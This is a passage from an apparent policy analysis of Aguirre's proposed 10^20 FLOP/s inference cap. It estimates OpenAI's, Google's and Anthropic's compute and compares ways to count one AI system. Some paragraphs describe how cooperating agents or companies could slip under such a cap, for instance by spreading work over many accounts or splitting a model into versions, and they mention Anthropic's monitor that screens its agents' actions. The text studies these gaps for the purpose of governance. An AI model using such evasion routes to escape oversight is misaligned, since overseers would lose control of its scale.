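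Epoch then checked the estimate from chips against usage. It estimated that ChatGPT sent 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each, and that developers added a quarter as many tokens again, for a total of about 20 trillion a day. It estimated that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At that size, 20 trillion tokens a day would take 2.3 × 10^19 to 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The estimate from chips falls near the top of that range.

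Two of these inputs look wrong. The figure of 4 billion messages assumes that the previous year's growth continued, while OpenAI's user count suggests about 3 billion. The developer share was too low, because OpenAI announced 8.6 trillion tokens a day that October, about twice Epoch's figure. Correcting both still gives about 20 trillion tokens, because the errors happen to cancel.

The average of 4,000 tokens per message is harder to defend. Reasoning models produced about 1,400 to 1,800 tokens in Epoch's own small test, and most messages in 2025 went to models that wrote less. The average could be that high only if many users pasted in long documents or ran searches that read many pages.

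A larger model could account for the difference with fewer tokens. If GPT-5 had 300 billion active parameters and handled all the traffic in the table, the total would be 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the same as Epoch's estimate from chips. The chips would then have run at about a quarter of their 16-bit rating. Since OpenAI also sent many requests to smaller models, the average number of active parameters was probably lower.

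OpenAI therefore probably performed between 2 × 10^19 and 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in October 2025. It had about 1.8 times as many inference chips at the end of December. If those were as busy as in October, the top of the range would rise to about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s. OpenAI has added many more chips since then. The estimate of 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for all its traffic in late 2026 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

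### Why the chips seem so underused

The gap looks even larger in calculations based on what the hardware can do. Epoch AI's model of a Blackwell rack, fitted to benchmark runs, gives 3.6 million tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, including prompt tokens. A language model three times as large would run at about a third of that rate. At that rate, about 100 racks could have handled OpenAI's chat and developer traffic in October 2025, which came to about 117 million tokens a second. Those racks would hold 7,300 chips, equivalent to 18,500 H100s, or 4% of the inference fleet.

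The gap is similar worldwide. Epoch cites an estimate by Exponential View, a research newsletter, that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch calculates that with prompts of 8,000 tokens, the world's Blackwell chips could read 160 billion tokens a second while writing 20 billion. The estimated 5 billion is less than 3% of that total. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, it is about 8% of what the chips could process. Blackwell chips were only about 40% of the world's AI capacity, so the shares of total capacity are lower.

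Yet Anthropic said in its filing that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware. Both can be true if real services get far less out of their chips than benchmark runs do. A service runs many models, and each needs its own chips even when few people are using it. The service also has to answer quickly, which limits how many users can share a rack. In 2025, more than half of OpenAI's chips were from the older and slower Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

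Costs support this explanation over a large uncounted workload. Epoch AI puts rental prices in August 2025 at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour. At those prices, 480,000 H100-equivalents cost $15 million to $18 million a day. OpenAI's chat and developer traffic came to about 10 trillion tokens a day, so the chips cost $1.50 to $1.80 per million tokens. A year later, after prices had fallen, the average market price was 99 cents per million tokens. If most of the fleet had been doing work missing from the published counts, the cost per counted token should have been many times the market price. The comparison is rough because it mixes models of different sizes and tokens of different kinds, but it is consistent with uncounted work about as large as the counted work, not twenty times as large.

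Google's figures allow a similar but less detailed comparison. Google probably performed close to 10^20 FLOP/s in May 2026, which is 6% of the 16-bit rating of DeepMind's fleet five months earlier. If half of that fleet was serving users, the compute was 13% of that half's rating, about the same share as OpenAI's in its busiest hour. But Google added chips in those five months, so the true share was lower. There is no comparable check for ByteDance, because Epoch AI has so far covered only American developers.

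## Does the 10^20 proposal's own definition add all users together?

Google's AI products may already use more than 10^20 FLOP/s, but only as a total across all their users. Whether that would exceed Aguirre's cap depends on how he defines an AI's computing rate. Appendix A of *Keep the Future Human* gives his definition as an example of how a regulator could count computation. Taken literally, it doesn't add together the chats of unrelated users. But his shortcut for estimating the rate includes everyone whose requests run on the same chips.

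### What Appendix A defines

The "compute causal graph" of an output is the set of all computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. For a chatbot's reply, it includes the arithmetic that produced the reply, the training of the model and the preparation of the training data. If another AI produced some of that data, the computation behind it counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the material.

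"Output Compute" is the total FLOP in the graph. For a GPT-4 reply that takes 10^14 FLOP, the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP from training plus 10^14 from the reply, or about one part in 200 billion. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP formally applies to this total, but it works mainly as a limit on training.

"Inference Compute Rate" measures how fast Output Compute grows over a series of outputs. Aguirre defines it as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. Training compute doesn't affect the rate because it adds the same amount to the Output Compute of every output in the series. The 10^20 FLOP/s cap applies to this rate, but Aguirre doesn't specify which outputs belong to one series.

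### One conversation or the whole service

In July 2025 ChatGPT sent about 29,000 replies a second, each using roughly 10^14 FLOP. Suppose everyone in a conversation received one reply every 30 seconds. The series could be the replies in one person's conversation or all the replies ChatGPT sends.

| | Conversation reading | Service reading |
|---|---|---|
| Series of outputs | replies to one person | replies to everyone |
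| Compute for the next output | 10^14 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP |
| Time between outputs | 30 seconds | 34 microseconds |
| Inference Compute Rate | 3.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Share of the 10^20 cap | one 30-millionth | 2.9% |

The rates differ by a factor of 870,000, which is the number of conversations going on at once (29,000 replies a second × 30 seconds). The rate rises with every new user under the service reading, but not under the conversation reading. A single conversation would reach the cap only if the model sent a 500-token reply every microsecond. Even OpenAI's heaviest known user, whose agents perform about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would be at less than 1/100,000 of the cap.

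Whether an "output" is a whole reply or a single token matters much less. A model that writes 50 tokens a second at 2 × 10^11 FLOP each performs 10^13 FLOP/s while it is writing. That is three times the figure in the table, which also averages in the time the person spends reading and typing.

### Why the definition works badly for strangers

Aguirre treats two descriptions of the rate as equivalent: the growth in Output Compute from one output to the next, and the compute used for the next output divided by the time between the two outputs. They agree if each output builds on the one before. In a conversation, the model reads its earlier replies before it writes a new one, so the causal graph of the tenth reply contains those of the first nine. Each reply then adds to Output Compute exactly the 10^14 FLOP used to produce it.

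A follow-up question leaves the earlier replies in the model's input unchanged, so the tracing probably continues through them, although someone could argue that each user message is a significant human change, which would stop it. An agent that works alone for hours fits the definition even better because no person intervenes between steps.

The two descriptions give different rates for unconnected users. If two people ask unrelated questions and each reply takes 10^14 FLOP, both replies have the same Output Compute, so the growth from one to the next is zero even though the second took as much computation as the first. Under the service reading, ChatGPT's rate would be zero by one description and 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s by the other.

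A regulator could avoid this by treating all chats as causally connected, so that every reply adds to the same running total. That would create a worse problem, because the total would count towards the limit of 10^27 FLOP. ChatGPT and Codex together perform about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, according to the central estimate for late 2026, and at that rate would reach the limit in about two years. Any popular chatbot would eventually become illegal just by staying in operation, which Aguirre surely doesn't intend.

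### The shortcut points to the service

In Appendix A, Aguirre also approximates the Inference Compute Rate of a single neural network doing inference at a steady rate as the total speed of the cluster running it. This is accurate if the whole cluster works on one problem, as when 1,000 H100s run a single research agent. But chatbot companies batch many users together. If a rack serves 870 people, as in Epoch AI's example, its total speed is 870 times the average rate of one conversation.

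The word "speed" also suggests that the cap applies to the chips' rated capacity rather than the computation they actually perform. If "cluster" covers all the chips OpenAI used for inference at the end of 2025, the company was far over the cap, since those chips had a combined capacity of 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

But "cluster" may mean something much smaller. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks can run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, each handling 64 requests at once. Five GB200 racks are rated at a combined 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, just under 1% of the cap. A worldwide service consists of many such groups, and if Aguirre's shortcut applies to each group separately, a company could keep adding groups without raising its rate.

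Aguirre's shortcut of equating a model's speed with the capacity of the chips that run it seems deliberate. He uses it again in the footnote that converts his reporting threshold into chips, where he describes the H100s as "doing inference".

### When are two people's chats independent?

The conversation reading works only if other people's chats are outside the causal graph. Aguirre counts an earlier computation if it could have affected the output through a physical path, unless there is "a clear reason to believe" that the output is independent of it. Users of one service share chips, memory and software, so a physical path nearly always exists. The company would have to explain why one user's chats don't affect another's output.

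The definition could fairly easily add together users whose requests share a batch. Everyone in a batch shares the model's parameters, but each user's numbers stay separate, and attention compares tokens only within the same text. The small exception is that the number of requests in a batch can affect how the chips round their results, and occasionally which word the model picks. Under the strictest interpretation of "could potentially change" the output, that would connect everyone in the batch.

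Stored prompts connect users even less. A service can process its standing instructions to the model once and reuse the result for everyone. That computation belongs in every reply's graph, but it doesn't depend on anything a user wrote. If two people upload the same 10,000-token document and the service reuses the stored version, the graph for the second person's reply includes the 2 × 10^15 FLOP used to process the document, but nothing from the rest of the first person's conversation.

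Memory across chats connects conversations, but usually only those of one person. A memory shared by a company's employees, or by a group of agents, would connect everyone who adds to it.

Training on users' chats connects far more people, because the old conversations enter the causal graph of every reply the new model writes. These conversations add to Output Compute but not to the rate, since their contribution is the same for each successive reply. They could add a lot, as a year of ChatGPT and Codex at 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s is 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly half of the 10^27 limit. However, a developer would presumably train on only a small part of that year's output, and some of the tracing might stop at the messages people wrote.

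None of these cases gives a regulator much reason to add up strangers' chats when measuring the rate. The service reading would be right for a model that kept learning from all its users as it ran, because each reply would depend on what everyone else had recently typed. Chatbots generally keep their parameters fixed between versions, but Aguirre is concerned about AI systems sharing what they learn. He cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's point that they can do this directly by exchanging parameter updates.

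Regulators would also need evidence of independence that doesn't rely on the company's word. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that log the FLOP they perform, along with a digital fingerprint of any data that comes from outside, including what users type. The log would take about 30 megabytes for a million separate sources, so it would be small for the 870,000 simultaneous conversations in the example. The design is meant to catch hidden training runs, such as when a developer claims that 80% of a data centre does inference but all of it is training one model. The log would show what data went in, but inspectors would still have to examine the software to find whether one user's data had affected another's reply.

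### "Connected neural networks and other software"

In the main text, Aguirre applies the limit to the inference that an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software" can perform. That phrase could describe all of ChatGPT, because the same software directs everyone's messages to a set of models and search tools. But the software that assigns requests to copies of a model doesn't pass results between them. If "connected" means that one network's results feed into another's, the phrase covers a team of cooperating agents but not copies that answer unrelated people. The causal graph also separates these two cases.

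The 10^18 FLOP/s trigger for a remote governor's permission depends on how chips are physically connected, whether they are working on one task or a million, so it helps little in deciding how to count users for the cap. Aguirre considers limits on connections between chips crucial because, at least for now, training a large model requires very fast links, while separate copies of a chatbot hardly need to communicate.

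He suggests that a speed limit on models could also work by restricting which chips may connect. A cap enforced this way would apply to each linked group of chips, so a company with several groups that weren't linked to each other could exceed 10^20 FLOP/s in total without breaking the rule.

### Which reading fits Aguirre's aims

The conversation reading fits his reasons for wanting a cap, which are the speed of a single AI and cooperation between copies. The causal graph covers both, because it adds up the computation of agents that use each other's results. It would count ByteDance's 500 city-building agents as one system, but not a million people's unrelated requests.

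The conversation reading also fits the way computation improves answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a system that compensates with repeated attempts, longer reasoning or several models working together. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* similarly predicts that users with more computation will have a more capable system when inference drives performance. In both cases the extra computation goes into one user's answer, so the conversation reading would count it.

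Aguirre's earlier proposal is the best evidence of what he had in mind. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, November 2023) suggested enforcing a speed limit as a minimum waiting time between successive computations in an AI system, whenever the computation leading up to the next step exceeded a threshold. This would slow down a single chain of reasoning but wouldn't restrict how many chains a company could run side by side.

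Aguirre's lower proposed cap of 10^16 FLOP/s makes little sense as a limit on a whole service. ChatGPT's users sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024. At 10^14 FLOP per message, that takes 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 52 times the cap. Yet Aguirre wrote that systems of GPT-4's generation would remain available and that the limits need not hurt AI companies.

The increase in the cap to 10^20 is unexplained, but he may have raised it because he had switched from measuring one stream of text to measuring a cluster. The new reporting threshold supports this. Under the conversation reading, a model would have to write 5 million tokens a second for one person before its developer had to report its speed, so the rule would apply to nobody. By contrast, the matching training threshold, 10^25 FLOP, already applied to GPT-4.

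The service reading is also easier to enforce. Aguirre wants limits that are "as unambiguous as possible", and a regulator can count a company's chips more easily than it can trace which computations influenced which replies. A company could disguise a team of cooperating agents as thousands of separate customers, but a cap on the total would still cover them.

Aguirre writes that AI kept under human control "would still be an enormous industry", with huge demand for specialised chips even under the caps, but this is consistent with both readings. Under the conversation reading, no existing chatbot comes anywhere near the cap. Under the service reading, each service could use about 100,000 H100s at full speed, and fifty such services would need as many chips as Google owned at the end of 2025. The industry could therefore be very large, but its biggest products would have to stop growing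 or switch to smaller models. Aguirre seems to expect some of that, since he describes the remaining demand as coming from "smaller models".

On balance, the definition doesn't add all users together. The shortcut does, but Aguirre calls it an approximation, and it is a very poor one for a chatbot with many users.

Aguirre doesn't appear to have clarified this since. In June 2026 the website of *Keep the Future Human* still had the same wording in Appendix A, along with an announcement of his later essay, *Control Inversion*. Koopmanschap and Barten list the cap simply as a processing speed. Aguirre proposes that a standards organisation, such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, write the detailed rules for measuring FLOP and FLOP/s. That organisation would have to decide which outputs form a series.

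## Which ways of counting a system put these services over the caps?

Whoever writes the detailed rules for a rate cap will have to decide which computations belong to one system. At least seven aggregation rules are plausible. From narrowest to widest, one system could be:

1. One session: the computation for one conversation or task between one user and the model.
2. One user account: everything a service is doing at one time for one customer.
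3. One serving instance: the work of one copy of a model, on one group of linked chips, for everyone it is answering.
4. One data centre: the work of all the chips at one site.
5. All copies of one model: the work of every serving instance that uses the same parameters, at any site.
6. One product: the work behind one named service, whichever models it uses.
7. One company: the work of every model that the company runs for its users and customers.

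The table compares these with three limits: Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, the strict limit of 10^19 that Koopmanschap and Barten list for *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's hard cap of 10^20.

The performed figures in the table are averages over a day or longer. They use the central value of 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, except where the example involves smaller models. Rated capacity is at 16 bits. In the session, account, model and product rows, it is 2.5 to 10 times the performed figure, based on an assumed utilisation of 10 to 40%. The other rows are calculated starting from the chips.

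| One system is | Example | Performed compute (FLOP/s) | Rated capacity (FLOP/s) | Highest limit exceeded, performed | Highest limit exceeded, rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | any chatbot at 35 tokens a second | 7 × 10^12 | 2–7 × 10^13 | none | none |
| One account | OpenAI's heaviest known user | 8 × 10^14 | 2–8 × 10^15 | none | none |
| One serving instance | a GB200 rack | 2.3 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^17 | none | none |
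| One data centre | Amazon's Indiana campus, 40% of chips serving users | 1.8–7.4 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 10^19 | 10^20 |
| One model | OpenAI's busiest, with half of all traffic | 1.7 × 10^19 | 4.3 × 10^19 to 1.7 × 10^20 | 10^19 | 10^19, perhaps 10^20 |
| One model | a large Gemini model with 30% of Google's tokens | 7.3 × 10^19 | 1.8–7.3 × 10^20 | 10^19 | 10^20 |
| One product | ChatGPT with Codex | 1.5 × 10^19 | 3.7 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^20 | 10^19 | 10^19, perhaps 10^20 |
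| One product | the Gemini app | 1–6 × 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^19 | 10^18 | 10^18, perhaps 10^19 |
| One company | OpenAI | 3.4 × 10^19 | 8.6 × 10^20 | 10^19 | 10^20 |
| One company | Google | about 10^20 | 7.8 × 10^20 | 10^19, perhaps 10^20 | 10^20 |

At 16 bits, nothing smaller than a data centre exceeds any of the limits, so a regulator who counts by groups of linked chips will find every chatbot within them. If the regulator counts by site, model or owner instead, everything except the Gemini app exceeds 10^19 on performed compute. This is because performed compute rises at least eightyfold between a rack and a data centre, and the limits of 10^18 and 10^19 both fall in that gap.

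### One conversation, one customer, one rack

Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. At the central value per token, that gives:

35 tokens per second × 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token = 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

10^20 FLOP/s ÷ 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 14 million sessions

About 1.4 million sessions fit under a cap of 10^19, and 140,000 under a cap of 10^18. ChatGPT probably writes about 1.5 million replies at once, since it sends roughly 51,000 a second and a 1,000-token reply takes 29 seconds at this speed. Google may have more, about 3.7 million sessions. Epoch AI estimates that Google's products write about 130 million tokens a second, if they read eight tokens for each one they write, although most of Google's computation would then go into reading.

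Making one session faster doesn't bring it near a limit either. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to benchmark runs on Nvidia chips and found a delay of about 5 milliseconds per step that didn't shrink with fewer users. That allows at most 200 steps a second, or about 600 tokens a second if speculative decoding triples the output. A session at that speed would perform 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly 1/800,000 of the higher cap, and write 86 times as fast as the seven tokens a second that Aguirre treats as the speed of human thought. So a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on each session would permit something close to what he fears, an AI that works about a hundred times faster than its overseers.

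A session could look much faster if the regulator measured it over a very short time. In Epoch AI's idealised model, a GB200 rack processes an 8,000-token prompt with about a millisecond of arithmetic. With Kimi K2.6, that takes about 5 × 10^14 FLOP, so the session runs at 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for that millisecond. Aguirre's definition smooths out such bursts because it divides the computation by the time between outputs. Even measured instantaneously, a session couldn't exceed the speed of the rack it runs on.

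The account rule adds together all of a customer's sessions. OpenAI's heaviest known user, at about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would stay far below 10^18 FLOP/s even if none of the tokens were stored text.

But an account can also belong to an employer. Epoch AI says that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or 23 million a second. If every token were new, that would take 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If each request reads 25,000 tokens and writes 1,000, with nine-tenths of the input stored, the figure falls to about 6 × 10^17. Epoch AI estimates that token use is growing around tenfold a year, both at Google and worldwide. If Meta's use grows as fast, even the lower figure would pass 10^18 within three months. Under the account rule, the supplier would then have to report a corporate customer as a system, but not a freelancer doing the same work.

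The account rule also depends on knowing who the customers are. *Beyond Training* lists users who spread requests over many false identities as one threat. It also notes that identity checks for AI computing were designed around large customers with long training jobs, while inference consists of a great many small requests, many of them written by programs.

A serving instance comes closer to the caps because it has hundreds or thousands of users. It would take 435 of the GB200 racks in the table to perform 10^20 FLOP/s, and about 560 to reach a rated capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Companies usually run one copy of a model on a single rack or a few racks, so no ordinary instance will come near the higher cap soon.

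The newest racks have reached the reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s at 4 bits. Epoch AI gives 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a GB200 rack and 1.08 × 10^18 for its successor, the GB300. Seventy-two Rubin chips have a combined 4-bit rating of 2.5 × 10^18. At the 40% utilisation of Epoch AI's modelled GB200 rack, including attention, they would perform about 10^18 FLOP/s. A rule that treats each copy of a model as one system would then bring almost every commercial model into Aguirre's reporting scheme within one generation of chips, though each copy would still be at about 1% of the hard cap.

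### One site, one model, one product, one company

OpenAI and Google don't publish how much of their traffic each data centre handles, so the test case is Amazon's Indiana campus, which has 470,000 H100-equivalents, mostly for Anthropic. The table uses an assumed share of 40% of those chips serving Claude's users, near the middle of the range that Anthropic's filing implies for the end of 2025. At 10 to 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 1.8 to 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is over the lower cap and under the higher one, but the chips' rated capacity is nearly twice the higher cap.

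To perform 10^20 FLOP/s at 20% utilisation, a site would need about 500,000 H100-equivalents running only inference. That is more than half of the chips OpenAI used for inference worldwide at the end of 2025. A data centre therefore exceeds the 10^20 FLOP/s cap easily if the cap counts rated capacity, but only with difficulty if it counts the computation actually performed.

A site rule can also count competitors as one system. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents out part of its data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's own AI division ran models in the same building, the rule would add their computation together, and whether each company complied would depend on how much the others were running.

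Adding up all copies of one model requires knowing how a company divides its traffic among its models, which neither OpenAI nor Google discloses. OpenAI's busiest model performs 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s if it handles half of the company's computation, and 3.4 × 10^19 if it handles all of it. Either way, the total lies between the two caps.

Google's May 2026 total comes close to 10^20 FLOP/s if models with 15 billion active parameters handle 70% of its tokens and models with 100 billion handle the other 30%. The small models would then perform 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s and the large ones 7.3 × 10^19. If there were one model of each size, the large one would use nearly three times as much of the cap as the small one, while handling less than half as many tokens. Counting each model separately would therefore restrict a company's best model most, which fits the purpose of the caps better than counting users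 does.

However, this rule needs a definition of "the same model". A company could retrain a model slightly for each line of business and argue that the versions were separate models. Aguirre's table of risk tiers applies the cap to "any model" above 10^20 FLOP/s, and "any model" could mean one running copy or all of them.

If each product counts as a system, the result depends partly on how a company divides its services. ChatGPT with Codex runs at 1.5 times the lower cap, while the Gemini app is well below it. Much of the difference comes from Google spreading its AI across several products, including Search. Together, Google's products probably used about 70% of its tokens in May. At the average model size that puts Google's total at 10^20 FLOP/s, those tokens would take about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If Google merged these services into one product, that product would exceed the lower cap about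 sevenfold, even though the models would be doing the same work.

The company rule gives the largest figure for OpenAI when the regulator counts chips. The 870,000 H100-equivalents that served its customers in December 2025 had a rated capacity of 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, almost nine times the higher cap and 120 million times the rate of a single ChatGPT session. That capacity has almost certainly grown since, because Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If inference capacity grew in step with spending, it would be about 26 times the higher cap.

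If only performed compute counts, the estimate from token counts puts OpenAI at a third of the higher cap, 10^20, but the estimate from its chips reached 1.2 × 10^20 for October 2025. OpenAI is probably below the cap, but not by a wide enough margin to be sure of legal compliance.

For Google, it is unclear which chips to count. The rated figure in the table covers half of the chips available to DeepMind, which is a guess at the share that serves users. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents in all, and it rents many of them to other firms. If those firms' computation counts as Google's, its rated capacity was about 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, fifty times the higher cap.

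Peak traffic could push three examples over the higher cap on performed compute. Aguirre's appendix would require a developer claiming the compute exemption from strict liability to estimate its "maximal Inference Rate", so peak traffic matters more than average traffic. If traffic peaks at 1.5 times the average, Google's total rises from about 10^20 to clearly above it. The large Gemini model and the Amazon campus, at the top of its range, both reach about 1.1 × 10^20. Every other example stays between the same two limits as at average traffic.

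### Thirty thousand agents counted as one system

A large group of agents working for one owner is a better test of whether narrow rules are too narrow than a chatbot, whose users really are strangers to one another. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, includes figures on the agents that the company uses to build its own models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. They did research and engineering and made more than a billion decisions that month, as Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports.

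If each agent writes 35 tokens a second without pause, the whole fleet performs:

30,000 agents × 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 2.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The number of decisions gives a second estimate of the fleet's computation. A billion decisions in August is about 370 a second, or one every 80 seconds for each agent. If each decision takes one request that reads 25,000 tokens, nine-tenths of them stored, and writes 1,000, the fleet processes 1.3 million new tokens a second. That takes 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Both estimates are rough, but they use different inputs and both come to about a quarter of 10^18 FLOP/s. The agreement is partly luck, because the decision count may include agents on other platforms and a decision may take more than one request.

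If a regulator counted all 30,000 agents as one system, it would run at about a fifth of the rate at which Aguirre would require a report, and 1/500 of the hard cap. The fleet would just pass the reporting threshold if each token took 10^12 FLOP, a high value for a very large model or very long texts. It would also pass the threshold, at about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, if Anthropic stored no prompts and had to process everything afresh. No reasonable assumption brings the fleet to 10^19 FLOP/s.

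The narrower counting rules restrain the fleet even less. If each session is counted separately, each agent runs at less than 1/100,000 of the reporting threshold. If each serving instance is counted separately, the fleet would fill about twelve GB200 racks if they ran at 10% of their 16-bit rating. Each rack would carry 2,500 agents and would look to a regulator like any other rack.

Anthropic would need 14 million agents to reach a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, about 480 times as many as in August. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the company's stock-market filing that the value of internal Claude use, at the prices Anthropic charges customers, rose more than 250 times between January and September 2026, which is a doubling every month. If the fleet's computation had grown at the same rate and continued to after August, it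 would reach the cap around May 2027.

It probably won't. Part of the rise in value may reflect more expensive models, and January was presumably a low starting point. Performing 10^20 FLOP/s at 20% utilisation would occupy about 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than 40% of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. The supply of chips would soon limit monthly doubling.

The 30,000 agents may not count as one system, since most of them presumably have separate assignments. But they change the same code, and Business Standard reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to it in September. One agent's output therefore continually becomes another's input. Under Aguirre's definition, which traces the computations that could have influenced an output, these links would join the agents except where a person had significantly changed the work in between. Mint reports that humans still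 supervise even the 26% of research work that Claude leads, so how much of the fleet counts as one system would depend on whether supervising the work counts as significantly changing it.

This fleet resembles what Aguirre worries about far more closely than ChatGPT does. Its agents all work for one company, on a shared codebase, to build more capable AI. Anthropic says a monitoring program screens every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 in August. Separate software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These figures come from Anthropic, which says it will bring in outside evaluators to check such measurements.

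ChatGPT with Codex, though, performs about 70 times as much total computation as the fleet. A cap on a company's total computation that was low enough to restrain these agents would have shut down ChatGPT long before. Aguirre's 2024 cap of 10^16 FLOP/s, which he has since abandoned, would have allowed about 1,400 agents if applied only to those that cooperate. His 2025 cap, applied in the same way, allows 14 million. At 35 tokens a second each, compared with seven for a person, they would produce as much as 70 million people working around the clock.

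### Should strangers' chats count together?

People who object to totals point out that a chatbot's users have almost nothing in common. If ChatGPT added 100 million users to its 1.2 billion and OpenAI added chips to match, the computation used for chat would rise by about a twelfth, but no conversation would become faster or smarter. The total would measure the service's popularity, while the proposed caps are meant to protect against superintelligence.

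Research on how computation improves answers supports this objection. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing computation spent on running a model with computation spent on pre-training, the main stage of training on large amounts of text:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

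In the formula, an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and inference means the computation spent on one task. Using a hundred times more computation on a task therefore helps about as much as 25 times more pre-training. Adding users doesn't change the result, because the computation for each task stays the same.

The best reply in favour of counting totals is that only scheduling separates the users. OpenAI's software sends each request to a copy of the model that has room for it, and the hardware doesn't reserve chips for particular people, so the company could stop accepting chats and put the same chips on one project. The total rate is the number of tasks multiplied by the computation rate of each, and the owner chooses how to divide it. Ord describes the same trade-off when he notes that a company whose model uses 100 times more inference on each task can run only 1% as many tasks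 on its chips. A cap on the total limits computation however the owner arranges the work, whereas a cap on each session doesn't limit the number of sessions.

ChatGPT and Codex use 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, as much computation as 2.1 million sessions running at once. If OpenAI gave all of it to one problem for as long as an ordinary session lasts, the gain by Ord's rule of thumb would equal about 4.4 extra orders of magnitude of pre-training. GPT-4 would need more than 10^29 FLOP of training to match that, a hundred times the limit Aguirre proposes. A company could comply with every limit on training and on individual sessions and still have the capacity to do this.

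A limit on everything a company runs also spares the regulator from working out what the chips are doing and for whom. Ord objects to thresholds that count both training and inference because they would depend on how people use a model, while current rules aim at "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A limit on one session or one cooperating group has the same weakness, since an inspector must find out both. Koopmanschap and Barten build their analysis on a similar principle, that wherever enough capacity exists to violate an agreement, someone must have it under control.

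Opponents can answer that the switch would gain much less than the arithmetic suggests. Ord warns against relying too heavily on his formula, and says that many ways of using extra inference stop improving results after a point. The largest increase he cites is for OpenAI's o3 model, which used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau. Ten thousand ordinary sessions perform 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so the largest increase known to help when he wrote in 2025 comes to about a fourteenth of the reporting threshold. Even his hypothetical increase of 100,000 times comes to only 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He expected developers to push the plateaus back, and they have had more than a year to do so, but they would have to push them back a long way before 10^20 FLOP/s on one problem was useful.

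The gains also vary by task. Ord says extra inference helps most on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in some mathematics and coding, and on work that takes people a long time. On those tasks, a million copies can each try a different approach, and the answers that pass the test can be kept. The copies can't combine into one that runs a million times faster, because the fixed delay in each step limits any single stream to a few hundred tokens a second on current Nvidia racks.

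The remaining danger is that copies could cooperate. Opponents of totals have a better remedy for this, which is to keep counting only computations that feed into one another, but lower the cap. A cap of 10^17 FLOP/s on this count would not affect any human conversation, but it would have halved Anthropic's fleet if those agents counted as connected. Supporters of totals would answer that a company could disguise such agents as unrelated customers. This weakness matters more with agents than with people, because a program can open accounts and spread its work among them.

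A cap in FLOP/s doesn't limit how long a model works on a problem, whichever rule applies. A model that uses 1,000 times more computation by working 1,000 times longer still runs at the same rate.

But the worry that OpenAI could switch all its chips to one purpose supports a cap on the compute the chips could perform, rather than the compute they do perform, which is what message and token counts estimate. The company's inference chips alone had a capacity of 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, 25 times its estimated performed total. Chips that are idle at night or busy with research are as easy to redirect as those answering chats. The purpose could also be training. If those inference chips, equivalent to 870,000 H100s, could train one model together at 40% utilisation, they would reach Aguirre's training limit of 10^27 FLOP in about 34 days, though training needs much faster links between chips than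 serving a chatbot does.

A cap on the compute performed for all users together is harder to defend than a cap on each session or on rated chip capacity. It doesn't track the speed of any one AI, as a session cap does, or what a company could do if it decided to use its chips differently, as a capacity cap does. Supporters of counting totals should therefore prefer a cap on rated capacity, which doesn't depend on how much people use chatbots. All five of the largest American developers had fleets with at least six times 10^20 FLOP/s of capacity at the end of 2025, so they would have exceeded the cap even if nobody had sent a message.

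The strength of the switching argument depends on how much more a million cooperating copies can do than a thousand. The plateaus Ord describes give reason to doubt that the gain is anywhere near a thousandfold, though less reason in programming and mathematics, where a company trying to automate AI research would be most likely to use the copies.

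## What would staying under a cap on the total require of a service?

Suppose a regulator takes the strictest view and counts everything a company's chips do for its users and customers as the work of one system. OpenAI is the best test case because it has published both its user numbers and its electrical capacity. By the central estimate, its chips perform about a third of the 10^20 FLOP/s that Aguirre proposed as a cap. Their rated capacity reached 10^20 FLOP/s more than a year before that proposal.

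### When OpenAI passed the caps

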